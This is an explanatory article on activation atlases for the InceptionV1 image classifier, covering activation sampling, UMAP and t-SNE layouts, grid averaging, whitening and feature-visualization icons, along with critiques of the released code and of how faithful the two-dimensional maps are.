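# Activation atlases and the discovery of exploitable correlations in image classifiers

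## Image classifiers, activations and feature visualization

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph a label from a fixed list, such as "frying pan" or "snorkel". Since 2012 the most accurate classifiers have been neural networks. They learn to tell a frying pan from other cookware through training, which adjusts millions of numerical weights until the labels are mostly correct, rather than from rules written by their designers. Training doesn't explain how the finished weights work. An activation atlas is one way to examine them. It is a large map of small synthetic pictures, each representing a pattern that occurs inside one layer of the classifier. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* and used it to find mistakes that they could then cause deliberately.

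### How InceptionV1 turns a photograph into 1,000 scores

The original atlases show the inside of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built this network for the 2014 round of an annual ImageNet contest and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). ImageNet holds over 14 million photographs that people labelled by hand in more than 20,000 categories, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The contest used 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training photographs. Some classes are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, and each photograph has only one label, whatever else it shows. A training photograph labelled "snorkel" may also show water, skin and fish, and the label doesn't indicate which part of the image is the snorkel.

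The contest ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right class is not among the network's five best guesses. InceptionV1 won with an error of 6.67%, which Szegedy and colleagues reached by averaging the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each photograph. One network with one crop had an error of 10.07%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) estimates the error of two human annotators at 5.1% and 12.0%. By 2017 the winning error had fallen to 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

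Later networks soon overtook InceptionV1, but Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) chose it for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* because its neurons seemed unusually easy to interpret. Their group included four of the five atlas authors. Starting with such a network is sensible, but it means that a method may look better on InceptionV1 than it would on another network.

The network takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. These values pass through a stack of layers, most of them convolutional. A convolutional layer contains a set of detectors, each with its own weights. Each detector multiplies the values in a small window of the layer below by its weights and adds up the products. If the sum is negative, it becomes zero. The detector repeats this with the same weights at every position of the window, so a detector that responds to a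 dog's ear at the top left of a photograph also responds to one at the bottom right.

From the layer called mixed3a upwards, InceptionV1 consists of nine blocks that run detectors of several window sizes side by side and join their outputs. In mixed4c, for example, 128 detectors have a window of a single position, 256 have a window of 3 by 3, 64 have one of 5 by 5, and another 64 take their input from a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. That makes 512. Further pooling steps, before mixed4a and again before mixed5a, halve the width and height of the grid. The design that Szegedy and colleagues published has these sizes:

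| Layer | Grid of positions | Detectors at each position |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 |
| mixed4a, mixed4b, mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |

After mixed5b the network averages each detector's values over the 49 positions, which leaves 1,024 numbers. A final layer turns these into one raw score for each class, the logit. For a class $c$ it is

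$$z_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{1024} w_{c,k}\,\bar{h}_k$$

where $\bar{h}_k$ is the average value of detector $k$, $w_{c,k}$ is the weight with which that detector counts for or against the class, and $b_c$ is a constant. The softmax function then converts the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A class's probability can change even when its logit does not. Suppose only two classes matter, with logits of 5 and 3. The first class then has a probability of about 88%. If the second logit drops to 1, the first class's probability rises to about 98%, although its own logit is still 5. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes logits as the evidence for each class, and research on atlases uses them because they show the evidence for a class separately from the evidence against its rivals.

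### Activation vectors

Researchers call the detectors neurons and a neuron's output at one position its activation. In InceptionV1, an activation is a unitless number that is zero or positive. Zero means that the neuron's pattern is absent from that part of the image or too weak to register, and a larger value means a stronger response.

A layer applies the same neurons at every position in a photograph, so its output is a three-dimensional block of numbers, with two dimensions for position and one for the neurons. An activation vector is the list of values that all the layer's neurons take at one position. One photograph yields 196 activation vectors of 512 numbers each at mixed4c, and 784 shorter ones at mixed3a. Each vector describes a patch of the photograph. The patches overlap, and they are larger in later layers because each layer draws on windows of the one before.

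An activation vector of mixed4c can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space with one axis for each neuron. If two patches excite the same neurons to a similar degree, their points are close together. A single neuron is one direction in this space, and any combination of neurons is another direction.

### Feature visualization

A list of 512 numbers means little to a human reader, and feature visualization replaces it with a picture. Training adjusts the weights of a network to fit a set of images. Feature visualization holds the weights still and adjusts an image. Starting from random noise, a program computes how a chosen neuron's activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the step many times. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, write the goal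 as

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \big(\Phi(x) - R(x)\big)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the neuron's activation for the image $x$, and $R(x)$ is a penalty on images that do not look natural.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that optimization without any such constraint produces an image full of fine-grained noise. The neuron responds strongly to this noise, although nothing like it occurs in photographs. One of their remedies is to shift, rotate and rescale the image by small random amounts at every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Stronger remedies steer the image towards a learned model of real photographs. This gives more lifelike results but makes it harder to know whether a detail came from the network or from the model of photographs.

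The photographs that most strongly activate a neuron show both the cause of the response and whatever usually accompanies it. An optimized picture starts from noise, and everything in it is there because it raised the activation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) regard this as evidence of a causal link. Their examples from InceptionV1 include neurons in mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation, and a later neuron that responds to dogs' heads in any pose. These examples fit the general progression that Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes, from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects.

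A single picture of what a neuron responds to can be misleading. For one neuron in mixed4a, ordinary optimization produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several pictures that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, but all had a fur texture. A photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture also activated the neuron. Other neurons respond to things with no common element, such as one in mixed4e that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

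Findings like these led researchers to doubt that the single neuron is the right unit of study. Feature visualization can optimize an image for any direction in activation space, not just for a single neuron. But there are infinitely many directions, and in 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that they had "almost no clue" how to pick the meaningful ones.

A photograph can be used to choose which combinations of activations to visualize, because each patch of it produces a particular combination. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses this to make what the activation atlas paper calls an activation grid. A program feeds the photograph into the network and takes the activation vector at each position in a chosen layer. For each vector, it optimizes a small picture that produces a similar combination of activations, then places the picture at the matching position in a grid. A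 layer with 14 by 14 positions gives a mosaic of 196 pictures, arranged like the original scene. The grids for early layers show mostly edges, and those for later layers show more complex shapes and parts of objects. In one version, the area of each picture grows with the length of its vector, so patches with a weak response appear smaller.

### Seeing one neuron or one photograph

Pictures of single neurons cover a whole layer, but they show each neuron in isolation, and the network seldom uses neurons that way. Carter and colleagues compare neurons to letters. Someone who wants to know what English can express will learn far more from its common words than from its 26 letters. In mixed4c, the letters are the 512 neurons, and the words are the combinations of neurons that recur in patches of real photographs. An activation grid shows combinations, but only those that occur in one photograph.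 A reader who went through grids for thousands of photographs would have no good way to compare them or notice which combinations were common.

Two earlier methods had each solved half of this problem. In 2014, Karpathy's *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes* mapped 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. He ran each one through a network, recorded the 4,096 activations of a late layer, and used t-SNE, an algorithm that places high-dimensional points in two dimensions, to put photographs with similar activations near each other. The map gives an overview of how one network represents a whole dataset, but it displays only the photographs. If two neighbours both show a brown dog on a lawn, the viewer has to guess whether the fur, the grass or the pose brought them together. Karpathy also pointed out that two dimensions cannot preserve the distances between 4,096-number codes exactly, and in one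 version he drew red seams between neighbours whose codes are far apart.

Nguyen and colleagues started with a single neuron and asked how many different things activate it. For a class's output neuron, they took all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that class and recorded the 4,096 activations each produced in a late layer. They compressed these to 50 numbers per photograph, arranged the photographs in two dimensions with t-SNE and divided the arrangement into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and used the blurred average, instead of random noise, as the starting point for feature visualization.

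The bell pepper neuron gave separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers, where earlier methods tended to mix the colours. The grocery store neuron gave pictures of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. Some of the grocery store pictures looked so much like plain fruit that the network's top label for them was "custard apple" or "fig". Many training photographs of grocery stores show rows of fruit, so the network had learned to associate fruit with the class.

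Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert judged that this approach had limited success, and it still describes only one neuron at a time. An activation atlas arranges activations from about a million photographs by similarity, much as Karpathy did, but each region of the map shows a feature visualization of the region's average activation vector instead of photographs.

### Spurious correlations and the aims of the atlas

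An overview of this kind could satisfy curiosity about neural networks, but the researchers also wanted to find faults, particularly spurious correlations. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a class that holds in the training data even though the cue does not make anything a member of the class. Suppose a shop sells all its decaffeinated coffee in green bags. A new assistant who goes by the colour will hand over the right coffee until the supplier changes the packaging. Similarly, Olah told VentureBeat that a model may pick up something that "doesn't actually cause the answer to be true" but is correlated with the answer in the training set.

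Test error rates often don't reveal that a classifier relies on a cue that is merely correlated with a class. The test photographs usually come from the same collection as the training photographs, so a classifier that relies on the cue scores as well as one that doesn't. Finding the fault requires either testing the classifier on images where the cue and the class don't occur together, which is possible only if someone already suspects the cue, or examining the network's internals. OpenAI gives an example found by examining the internals, in which noodles count as evidence for "wok". It also describes a second kind of fault, in which a network uses the same feature for two unrelated classes.

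Distill, an online journal for machine learning research, published the atlas article on 6 March 2019. Carter, Armstrong and Johnson worked at Google, and Olah and Schubert at OpenAI. They claimed that atlases give people a comprehensible overview of the concepts in a network's hidden layers and can expose exploitable errors. Google's announcement of the same day, Carter's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), describes the atlas as a "machine-learned alphabet for images", although the article itself says that letters reveal less than words. OpenAI stressed auditing, noting that reviewers can read the code of critical software before anyone deploys it but had much less opportunity to review neural networks. The five researchers called atlases in their present form inadequate for designing better networks, partly because readers can conclude hardly anything from comparing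 the atlases of two slightly different models.

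## Sampling a million activations and laying them out in two dimensions

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* builds its maps from one million activation vectors, one from each of a million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs run through InceptionV1. At the layer mixed4c, these vectors form a table with a million rows and 512 columns. A layout algorithm, usually UMAP, places the rows as points on a plane. The plane is then divided into a grid, and the vectors in each cell are averaged. Each average later becomes one small picture, or icon.

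### Which activations enter the sample

Each photograph has 196 positions at mixed4c, so the 1.2 million training photographs could supply about 235 million vectors, of which the sample holds less than half a percent. Taking only one position per photograph makes the sample more varied, because neighbouring patches overlap and would often give almost the same vector. The released code draws new random positions for each layer, so the atlases of two layers do not show the same patches.

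Carter and colleagues avoid positions at the edge of the grid because of boundary effects. A detector's window there extends past the side of the photograph, and the network fills the missing part with zeros. However, the code that collects the activations excludes only two of the four edges. It numbers the 14 rows and columns of mixed4c from 0 to 13 and picks each coordinate with a function that includes its lower limit, 1, but not its upper limit, 14. It therefore skips the top row and left column but can still sample the bottom row and right column. Of the 169 remaining positions, 25 (about 15%) lie on an edge. On the 7 by 7 grid of mixed5b, 11 of the 36 remaining positions do (about 31%). If the published atlases came from this version of the code, a sizable share of their vectors may include boundary effects.

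An atlas can show only patterns that occur in its sample, so the sampled images have to resemble the ones the reader cares about, and there have to be enough of them to cover the layer's whole range. Carter and colleagues used training photographs because they wanted to see what the network had learned to recognise. Studying how it handles X-rays would require a sample of X-rays. The researchers suspect that the training photographs are also the reason the people in the atlases' icons have a uniform skin colour.

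"Activation Atlas" generally uses a million vectors but reports that 100,000 are often sufficient. This probably holds more for common patterns than for rare ones. A million vectors give about 1,000 patches per class, and 100,000 give about 100. If a snorkel covers 5% of the positions in a typical snorkel photograph, the large sample contains about 50 patches of snorkel and the small one about five, while both contain plenty of water. The sample therefore limits which faults a map can reveal. Noodles can appear on a map of training photographs because they appear in photographs of woks, but a combination that first occurs after deployment cannot appear there.

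### How UMAP and t-SNE place the vectors

A layout algorithm needs a measure of how much two vectors differ. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook of code that reproduces the method with 100,000 vectors from mixed4c, uses cosine distance:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine distance between two activation vectors depends only on the angle between them, not their lengths. With two neurons, the vectors (4, 0) and (8, 0) have a distance of 0, because the same neuron responds in both, only more strongly in one. A faint patch of grass and a vivid one can therefore count as the same. The vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) have a distance of 1, which is the largest possible value because activations in InceptionV1 are never negative.

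UMAP first turns the vectors into a graph. It links each vector to its nearest neighbours, 20 in the released settings, and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w_{j|i} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the distance from vector $i$ to its nearest neighbour, whose link always gets a weight of 1. UMAP picks $\sigma_i$ for each vector so that the weights of its links add up to the same total, about 4.3 for 20 neighbours. A vector in a sparse region is therefore linked as strongly as one in a crowded region, even if its neighbours are much further away. Two vectors can give their common link different weights, so UMAP combines the weights as $w_{ij} = w_{j|i} + w_{i|j} - w_{j|i}\,w_{i|j}$. Two weights of 0.5, for example, become 0.75. After this step the algorithm uses only the graph, not the 512 numbers.

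It then draws the graph. Starting from a rough arrangement, it pulls linked points together and pushes other points apart, so as to reduce the cross-entropy between the links and the picture:

$$C = \sum_{i<j}\left[w_{ij}\log\frac{w_{ij}}{v_{ij}} + (1-w_{ij})\log\frac{1-w_{ij}}{1-v_{ij}}\right]$$

The quantity $v_{ij}$ is close to 1 if two points lie close together on the plane and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first term is large when linked points lie far apart, and the second is large when unlinked points lie close together. Comparing all pairs would take too long, so each time UMAP pulls two linked points together, it also pushes one of them away from a few random points, five in the released settings. It goes over the graph 200 times. The minimum distance of 0.01 lets linked points sit almost on top of each other, which produces tight clumps with gaps between them. The notebook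 doesn't set a random seed, so a second run on the same vectors can give a somewhat different map.

t-SNE is ten years older and compares all pairs of points. In the account of Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, it starts by dividing a total of 1 among the possible neighbours of each vector:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\left(-\lVert x_k-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

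If a vector has two others at a distance of 1 and one at a distance of 3, and $\sigma_i$ is 1, the two near ones each have a probability of just under half and the far one has about 1%. The perplexity setting controls $\sigma_i$ and is roughly the number of neighbours with non-negligible probability. The notebook offers t-SNE as an option with a perplexity of 50, and Carter and colleagues preferred t-SNE for maps of a single class.

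t-SNE averages the shares that two vectors give each other, which yields a similarity $p_{ij}$ for each pair. It calculates a matching similarity $q_{ij}$ for the points $y_i$ and $y_j$ on the plane and moves the points to reduce the mismatch between the two:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}, \qquad \min_{y}\; \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

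Two close neighbours that end up far apart on the plane add a lot to this sum. A pair with $p_{ij}$ near zero adds almost nothing by itself, wherever its points lie, so t-SNE keeps such points apart only through the denominator that all the $q_{ij}$ share.

The conference poster *Reviewer #2* (2025) splits t-SNE and UMAP into the same two phases, describing the neighbour relations and arranging the points, and reports that they differ mainly in the second. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) attributes UMAP's more compact clusters to its stronger attraction. Some of the empty space between regions of an atlas therefore comes from the algorithm.

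### Averages within a grid cell

Before drawing a grid, the notebook finds the 1st and 99th percentiles of the positions along each axis, adds a margin of about a tenth of the range on either side, and moves every point beyond these limits to the border. This keeps every vector, although a comment in the code describes the step as removing outliers. The outliers are then averaged with the other vectors in the border cells, with which they may have nothing in common.

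The grid has 20 by 20 cells. With 100,000 vectors each of the 400 cells holds 250 on average, although the points clump, so some cells hold many more and others none. Cells with ten vectors or fewer stay blank. For every other cell $c$, containing $n_c$ vectors, the notebook goes back to the original 512 numbers and computes

$$\bar{v}_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c} v_i$$

Vector length affects the average but not the layout, so a patch that activates the layer ten times as strongly as another counts ten times as much in the average.

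The average is a fair summary of the vectors in a cell if they differ only slightly, but if they differ a lot, it can be a mixture that no photograph produced. Suppose a layer has just two neurons, one for fur and one for brickwork, and a cell contains two vectors, (4, 0) from a dog and (0, 4) from a wall. Their average is (2, 2), a moderate amount of both, and its icon would show something like furry bricks. A cell of patches that each contain both fur and brickwork could have the same average and so the same icon. Measuring how much the vectors in a cell vary would distinguish the two cases, but the notebook doesn't do this.

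Averaging can also hide a pattern. With 240 vectors at (4, 0) and ten at (0, 4), the average is (3.84, 0.16), and the brickwork is practically gone. A cue that occurs in only a few patches is easy to lose this way, even if it strongly affects how the classifier labels the photographs that contain it.

Smaller cells mix fewer kinds of activation but hold fewer vectors. A grid of 100 by 100 cells over 100,000 points leaves an average of ten per cell, which is the cut-off. Carter and colleagues compare choosing the cell size to choosing the bin width of a histogram, because the choice is somewhat arbitrary and a bad one can hide important features in the averages. Some of their interactive maps switch to smaller cells as the reader zooms in. They also warn that the settings of UMAP or t-SNE can strongly affect the output, and that the two algorithms can give different results from the same data.

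### Clustering the vectors before drawing them

A more obvious way to summarise a million vectors is to group them in the original space. k-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps. Spherical k-means does the same but measures closeness by angle. DBSCAN groups vectors in crowded regions and leaves isolated ones out. The centres k-means finds lie close to groups of real activations, whereas the average of the activations in a cell on a flattened map may not.

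Carter and colleagues tried all three and judged the resulting pictures subjectively worse and harder to interpret. They also wanted a map that readers could zoom into, and a grid can be made finer without moving anything. These are reasonable grounds for preferring the grid in an interactive article, but they have little bearing on accuracy, because a summary can look worse and still describe what the layer does more accurately. The researchers left the choice between the two approaches open.

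Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019), in *TopoAct*, object that averages taken over a two-dimensional layout inherit its errors. Their system clusters the vectors before drawing them. It uses 300,000 photographs, again with one random position from each. It divides the range of vector lengths into 70 overlapping intervals and runs DBSCAN on the vectors in each interval, using all 512 numbers per vector for mixed4c. Because the intervals overlap, a vector can belong to clusters in two neighbouring intervals. The system draws a graph with a dot for each cluster and a line between any two clusters that share a vector. TopoAct compares two vectors only if their lengths fall in the same interval, whereas the atlas uses cosine distance, which ignores length.

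The graphs contain branches and loops. At mixed4c, one cluster of 381 vectors comes mainly from the classes "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig", a grouping that looks accidental. Two branches lead away from it, one with clusters of animal legs, many from dogs and horses, and the other with clusters of human faces. Photographs of rugby players and elephants show both legs and faces, and photographs of wigs show faces. Rathore and colleagues also marked the same vectors on a UMAP layout with 20 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.01, and on a t-SNE layout with a perplexity of 50. In both, the points were scattered over the entire map, so an atlas built on either layout would not have shown the branches.

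To test whether the branches were real, they took about 86,000 vectors from the surrounding region and applied principal component analysis, which projects points onto the directions in which they vary most. The vectors from the branches formed groups distinct from their surroundings. This is some evidence that the branches are real, but not a strong test, because DBSCAN had selected those vectors for lying close together.

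Rathore and colleagues know of no practical automatic way to choose TopoAct's settings, and they warn that users may adjust them until the graph shows what they hoped to find. They also say that more work is needed to establish how stable the graphs are when the sample changes. Clusters range from a handful of vectors to thousands, and TopoAct pictures each one by its average, so a large and varied cluster can produce the same kind of mixture as a grid cell.

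### What two-dimensional layouts distort

How much the scattered branches should worry a reader depends on how often flattening introduces errors, and some errors are unavoidable. Suppose a vector has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other. This is easy to arrange in 512 dimensions. On a plane, if neighbours must lie within a certain distance and all other pairs must lie farther apart than that, only five such points fit around the centre. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves more generally that, for the overwhelming majority of neighbour graphs, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and others apart grows with the number of points. A drawing of such a graph in two or three dimensions must therefore get part of the neighbourhood structure wrong once there are enough points. Graphs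 made from photographs may well be easier to flatten than most, but a flat map of a large dataset shouldn't be assumed faithful without evidence.

Gaps between groups on the map are less informative than they look, as Bergam and colleagues showed for t-SNE. In the formula for $p_{j|i}$, adding the same constant to all squared distances multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. Squared distances of 1 and 4 therefore lead to the same picture as squared distances of 101 and 104, even though one neighbour is twice as far away as the other in the original data and less than 2% further away in the altered data. Bergam and colleagues could therefore take any dataset with clear clusters and construct another whose clusters barely stand apart, yet t-SNE has exactly the same possible outputs for both. When they altered measurements of 2,638 cells in this way, the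 plot was almost the same as the original.

The alteration does not change the ranking of the distances, so each point keeps the same nearest neighbours in the same order. The plot cannot show how much closer those neighbours are than the other points. UMAP does not have the exact property, but in the same experiment its plot also changed little apart from the positions of the clusters.

UMAP can also separate points that belong together. On 25,000 cells from lab-grown chimpanzee brain tissue, *EmbedOR* (2025) found that UMAP split groups that were close in the original data by the paper's own measure of distance, while t-SNE did this much less. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) applied UMAP to neural network activations, as the atlas does, but for a network that processes radio signals. The clusters became more compact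 but no longer matched meaningful differences between the signals, and the researchers suspected that UMAP had split a continuous region.

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, used t-SNE to lay out features from ResNet-18, a later image classifier than InceptionV1. Photographs that the classifier scored as ambiguous between two classes landed inside well-separated clusters, which made them look like clear cases. The researchers then added photographs of textures, which belonged to none of the network's ten classes. Some landed in the clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles, although their original features resembled those of both textures and the learned classes. On an atlas, vectors like these would enter the averages of cells where they don't belong.

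Bergam and colleagues also proved that no finished t-SNE layout can place a single point very far from all the rest, however extreme it was in the original data. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with ordinary transactions, while principal component analysis kept most of them apart. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless lists finding outliers among the tasks that suit both algorithms. The proof only limits how far away an outlier can appear, so a t-SNE plot may still show some outliers as slightly detached. But there is little reason to expect an unusual activation to appear at the edge of an atlas, particularly when the code has also moved stray points to the border.

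If UMAP splits a region in two, the atlas shows similar icons in two places, but each can still be an accurate average. A reader can notice this error by finding the same pattern twice. If UMAP puts unrelated vectors into one cell, the icon is wrong, and the reader can't tell by looking at it.

### Reading distances, areas and paths

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis systems and interviewed 12 researchers who use such maps and eight who study the algorithms. They found that people regularly use t-SNE and UMAP to judge how dense clusters are, how far apart they are and how well classes separate, none of which the layouts reliably preserve. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also found that researchers commonly interpret the distances between clusters. Both algorithms are better suited to finding a point's neighbours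 and identifying groups. *Ptolemy* (2026), which uses a UMAP map to organise data analyses, ranks the features of such a map by how much a reader can trust them. Closeness within a small neighbourhood is the most trustworthy, followed by membership of a group. A large distance means only that two things are unrelated, not how unrelated they are, and absolute position means nothing.

Adjacent icons in an atlas probably stand for similar activations. But readers can't infer anything about the network from fruit appearing at the top and text at the right, or from fruit lying closer to people than to buildings.

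Some atlases draw an icon larger if its cell contains more vectors. The number of vectors in a region is a count of sampled patches, but the area they cover depends on UMAP, which evens out differences in density by giving every vector the same total linkage. A large region with small icons may therefore represent as many patches as a small region with large icons.

Carter and colleagues also traced curved paths across the mixed4c atlas. Along one, the fruit in the icons seems to change in size and number. Another goes from a single person to a crowd, a third from water over a beach to rocky cliffs, and a fourth through plants that vary in blur. The researchers noted that they had drawn the paths afterwards, on the flattened map, and did not know what the paths corresponded to in the original space. The paths therefore do not show that the layer has a smooth internal scale for, say, the number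 of people in view.

Later work supports that caution. Liu and colleagues generated points from two overlapping groups, then moved an extra point in a straight line from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way across, its position on the t-SNE map jumped from one cluster to the other. In another test, t-SNE split a smooth rolled-up sheet of points into two separate pieces. A steady change in the activations can therefore appear as a jump on the map, and steady movement across the map may not correspond to a steady change in the activations. The order of the icons along a path may still be informative where each one resembles the next, but the pace at which they change is not a reliable guide to how quickly the activations change.

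To check whether the change along the path is gradual, one can measure the angle between each cell's averaged vector and the next, using all 512 numbers. Small angles of similar size would suggest that the change is gradual, while one large angle would reveal a jump that isn't visible on the map. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) recommends using experiments to confirm anything a UMAP plot suggests. For the path through the fruit, an experimenter could photograph one lemon, then three, then ten, and see whether the photos' activation vectors fall along the path in that order.

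## Turning an averaged activation into a picture

Each icon is a feature visualization with a cell's average activation as its target. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* calls this feature inversion, but the icon doesn't have to reproduce the average exactly. The program maximizes a score, and the choice of score affects which parts of the average appear in the icon.

### Scoring an image against the target

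Let $v$ be the target, which is the averaged vector of one cell, and let $h$ be the activation vector that the current image produces at one position of the layer. The usual score for visualizing a direction is the dot product

$$h \cdot v = \sum_k h_k v_k = |h|\,|v|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Turning $h$ towards $v$ raises this score, but so does making $h$ longer. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the target is (1, 1), with both equally active. An image with $h$ = (3, 3) has exactly the right direction and scores 6. An image with $h$ = (10, 0) excites only one of the neurons but scores 10. The search would therefore settle on a picture of one neuron's pattern instead of the combination.

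Carter and colleagues multiply the dot product by a power of the cosine:

$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(|h|\,|v|)^{n}} = (h\cdot v)\,\cos^{n}\theta$$

With $n$ = 4, the image with the right direction still scores 6 because its cosine is 1. The other image is 45 degrees off, so the fourth power of its cosine is 0.25 and its score falls to 2.5. Length still matters, because an image that is 45 degrees off scores higher than a perfectly aligned one if its activation vector is more than about 5.7 times as long. Under the plain dot product, it only has to be more than about 1.4 times as long.

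The length of $v$ multiplies every image's score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which image scores highest. A cell of weak activations can therefore get as vivid an icon as a cell of strong ones.

The released notebook, *Simple Activation Atlas*, uses the fourth power but computes the score differently:

$$J = d\cdot\max\!\left(0.1,\ \frac{d}{|h|}\right)^{4}, \qquad d=\frac{h\cdot v}{512}$$

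The floor of 0.1 probably helps at the start of the search, when the image is still noise and the cosine can be close to zero. Without the floor, small changes to the image would then barely alter the score, because the cosine is raised to the fourth power. With it, the program can increase the plain dot product until the directions begin to match.

However, the code applies the floor to $d/|h|$, which equals $\cos\theta$ times $|v|/512$ rather than $\cos\theta$ itself. This is because the code never divides by $|v|$, and it averages the products over the 512 neurons instead of adding them up. Even a perfect match exceeds 0.1 only if the target's length, $|v|$, is greater than 51.2. For a shorter target, the factor is 0.1 for every image, so the code just maximizes the dot product. The notebook doesn't print the lengths of its targets, so we can't tell from its output how often this happens.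 Gilboa and Gur-Ari give the same power and floor for their own atlases in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019), but they apply the floor to the cosine itself, which is probably what the code was meant to do.

### Whitening

Before scoring any image, the notebook also changes the target. It takes the table $A$ of $N$ sampled activation vectors, one per row, and computes a matrix of average products:

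$$C = \frac{1}{N}A^{\top}A, \qquad w = C^{-1}v$$

The entry of $C$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average product of neuron $i$'s and neuron $j$'s activations, so the diagonal contains each neuron's average squared activation. The notebook multiplies $v$ by the inverse of $C$ and uses the result, $w$, as the target instead of $v$.

For example, two neurons might have $C$ = diag(100, 1), a matrix with 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first neuron is often strongly active, and the second is rarely active. If a cell's average is $v$ = (10, 1), the first neuron accounts for nearly all of it. Multiplying by the inverse of $C$, diag(0.01, 1), gives $w$ = (0.1, 1), so the second neuron now has ten times the weight of the first.

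Whitening also adjusts for neurons that tend to respond together. Suppose both neurons have an average square of 1 and their average product is 0.9, so their activations usually rise and fall together. For a cell with the average (1, 0.5), the whitened target is about (2.9, −2.1). The second neuron is moderately active in this cell, but it is unusually weak given how active the first is. Its target value is therefore negative, and an image loses score by exciting it.

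Most forms of whitening first subtract each neuron's mean, so the matrix measures only variation. The notebook skips this step, so a neuron with a constant activation of 10 gets the same diagonal entry as one that has an activation of 20 on a quarter of the patches and zero on the rest.

Carter and colleagues found that whitening can improve the pictures but wrote that they "don't yet fully understand this phenomenon". Part of the explanation may be that $w$ gives the most selective detector of $v$, meaning the one that responds least to everything else in the sample. Of all vectors that have the same dot product with $v$, the one that points along $w$ has the smallest average squared dot product with the sampled activations. Without whitening, an image can score well by exciting neurons that are active in almost any photograph, so icons from different parts of the map could look alike.

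This selectivity makes the icon less faithful to the average. In the example with $v$ = (10, 1), an image that reproduced the average exactly would be 79 degrees away from $w$, while one that excited only the second neuron would be within 6 degrees of it. The code's angle term, where the floor lets it act, therefore steers the image away from the average that the icon is supposed to depict. Comparing whitened activations with a whitened target would avoid this, but the code whitens only one of the two. As a result, an icon shows what is unusual about a cell more than what the cell mostly contains.

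That can help someone looking for rare cues. The cell of 240 fur patches and ten brickwork patches had an average of (3.84, 0.16). Assume the two neurons never respond to the same patch. Whitening then gives brickwork the larger share of the target if the fur neuron's mean squared activation over the whole sample is more than 24 times the brickwork neuron's. The icon might then show mostly bricks, even though 96% of the cell's patches are fur. A reader would notice the cue but overestimate how common it is.

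### Running the optimization

The notebook represents each image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine ripples, and adjusts the strength of the waves instead of the pixels. This is the Fourier parameterization that *Feature Visualization* recommends. Pooling steps and convolutions that skip positions leave checkerboard patterns in the calculated pixel changes, and these patterns seem to be an important source of the noise in unconstrained pictures. Scaling the waves so that coarse and fine ones start with equal energy slows the build-up of fine noise. This scaling affects which of the many good images the search is likely to reach, but not which image has the highest score. For colour, the notebook similarly adjusts combinations of red, green and blue that vary independently in the training photographs.

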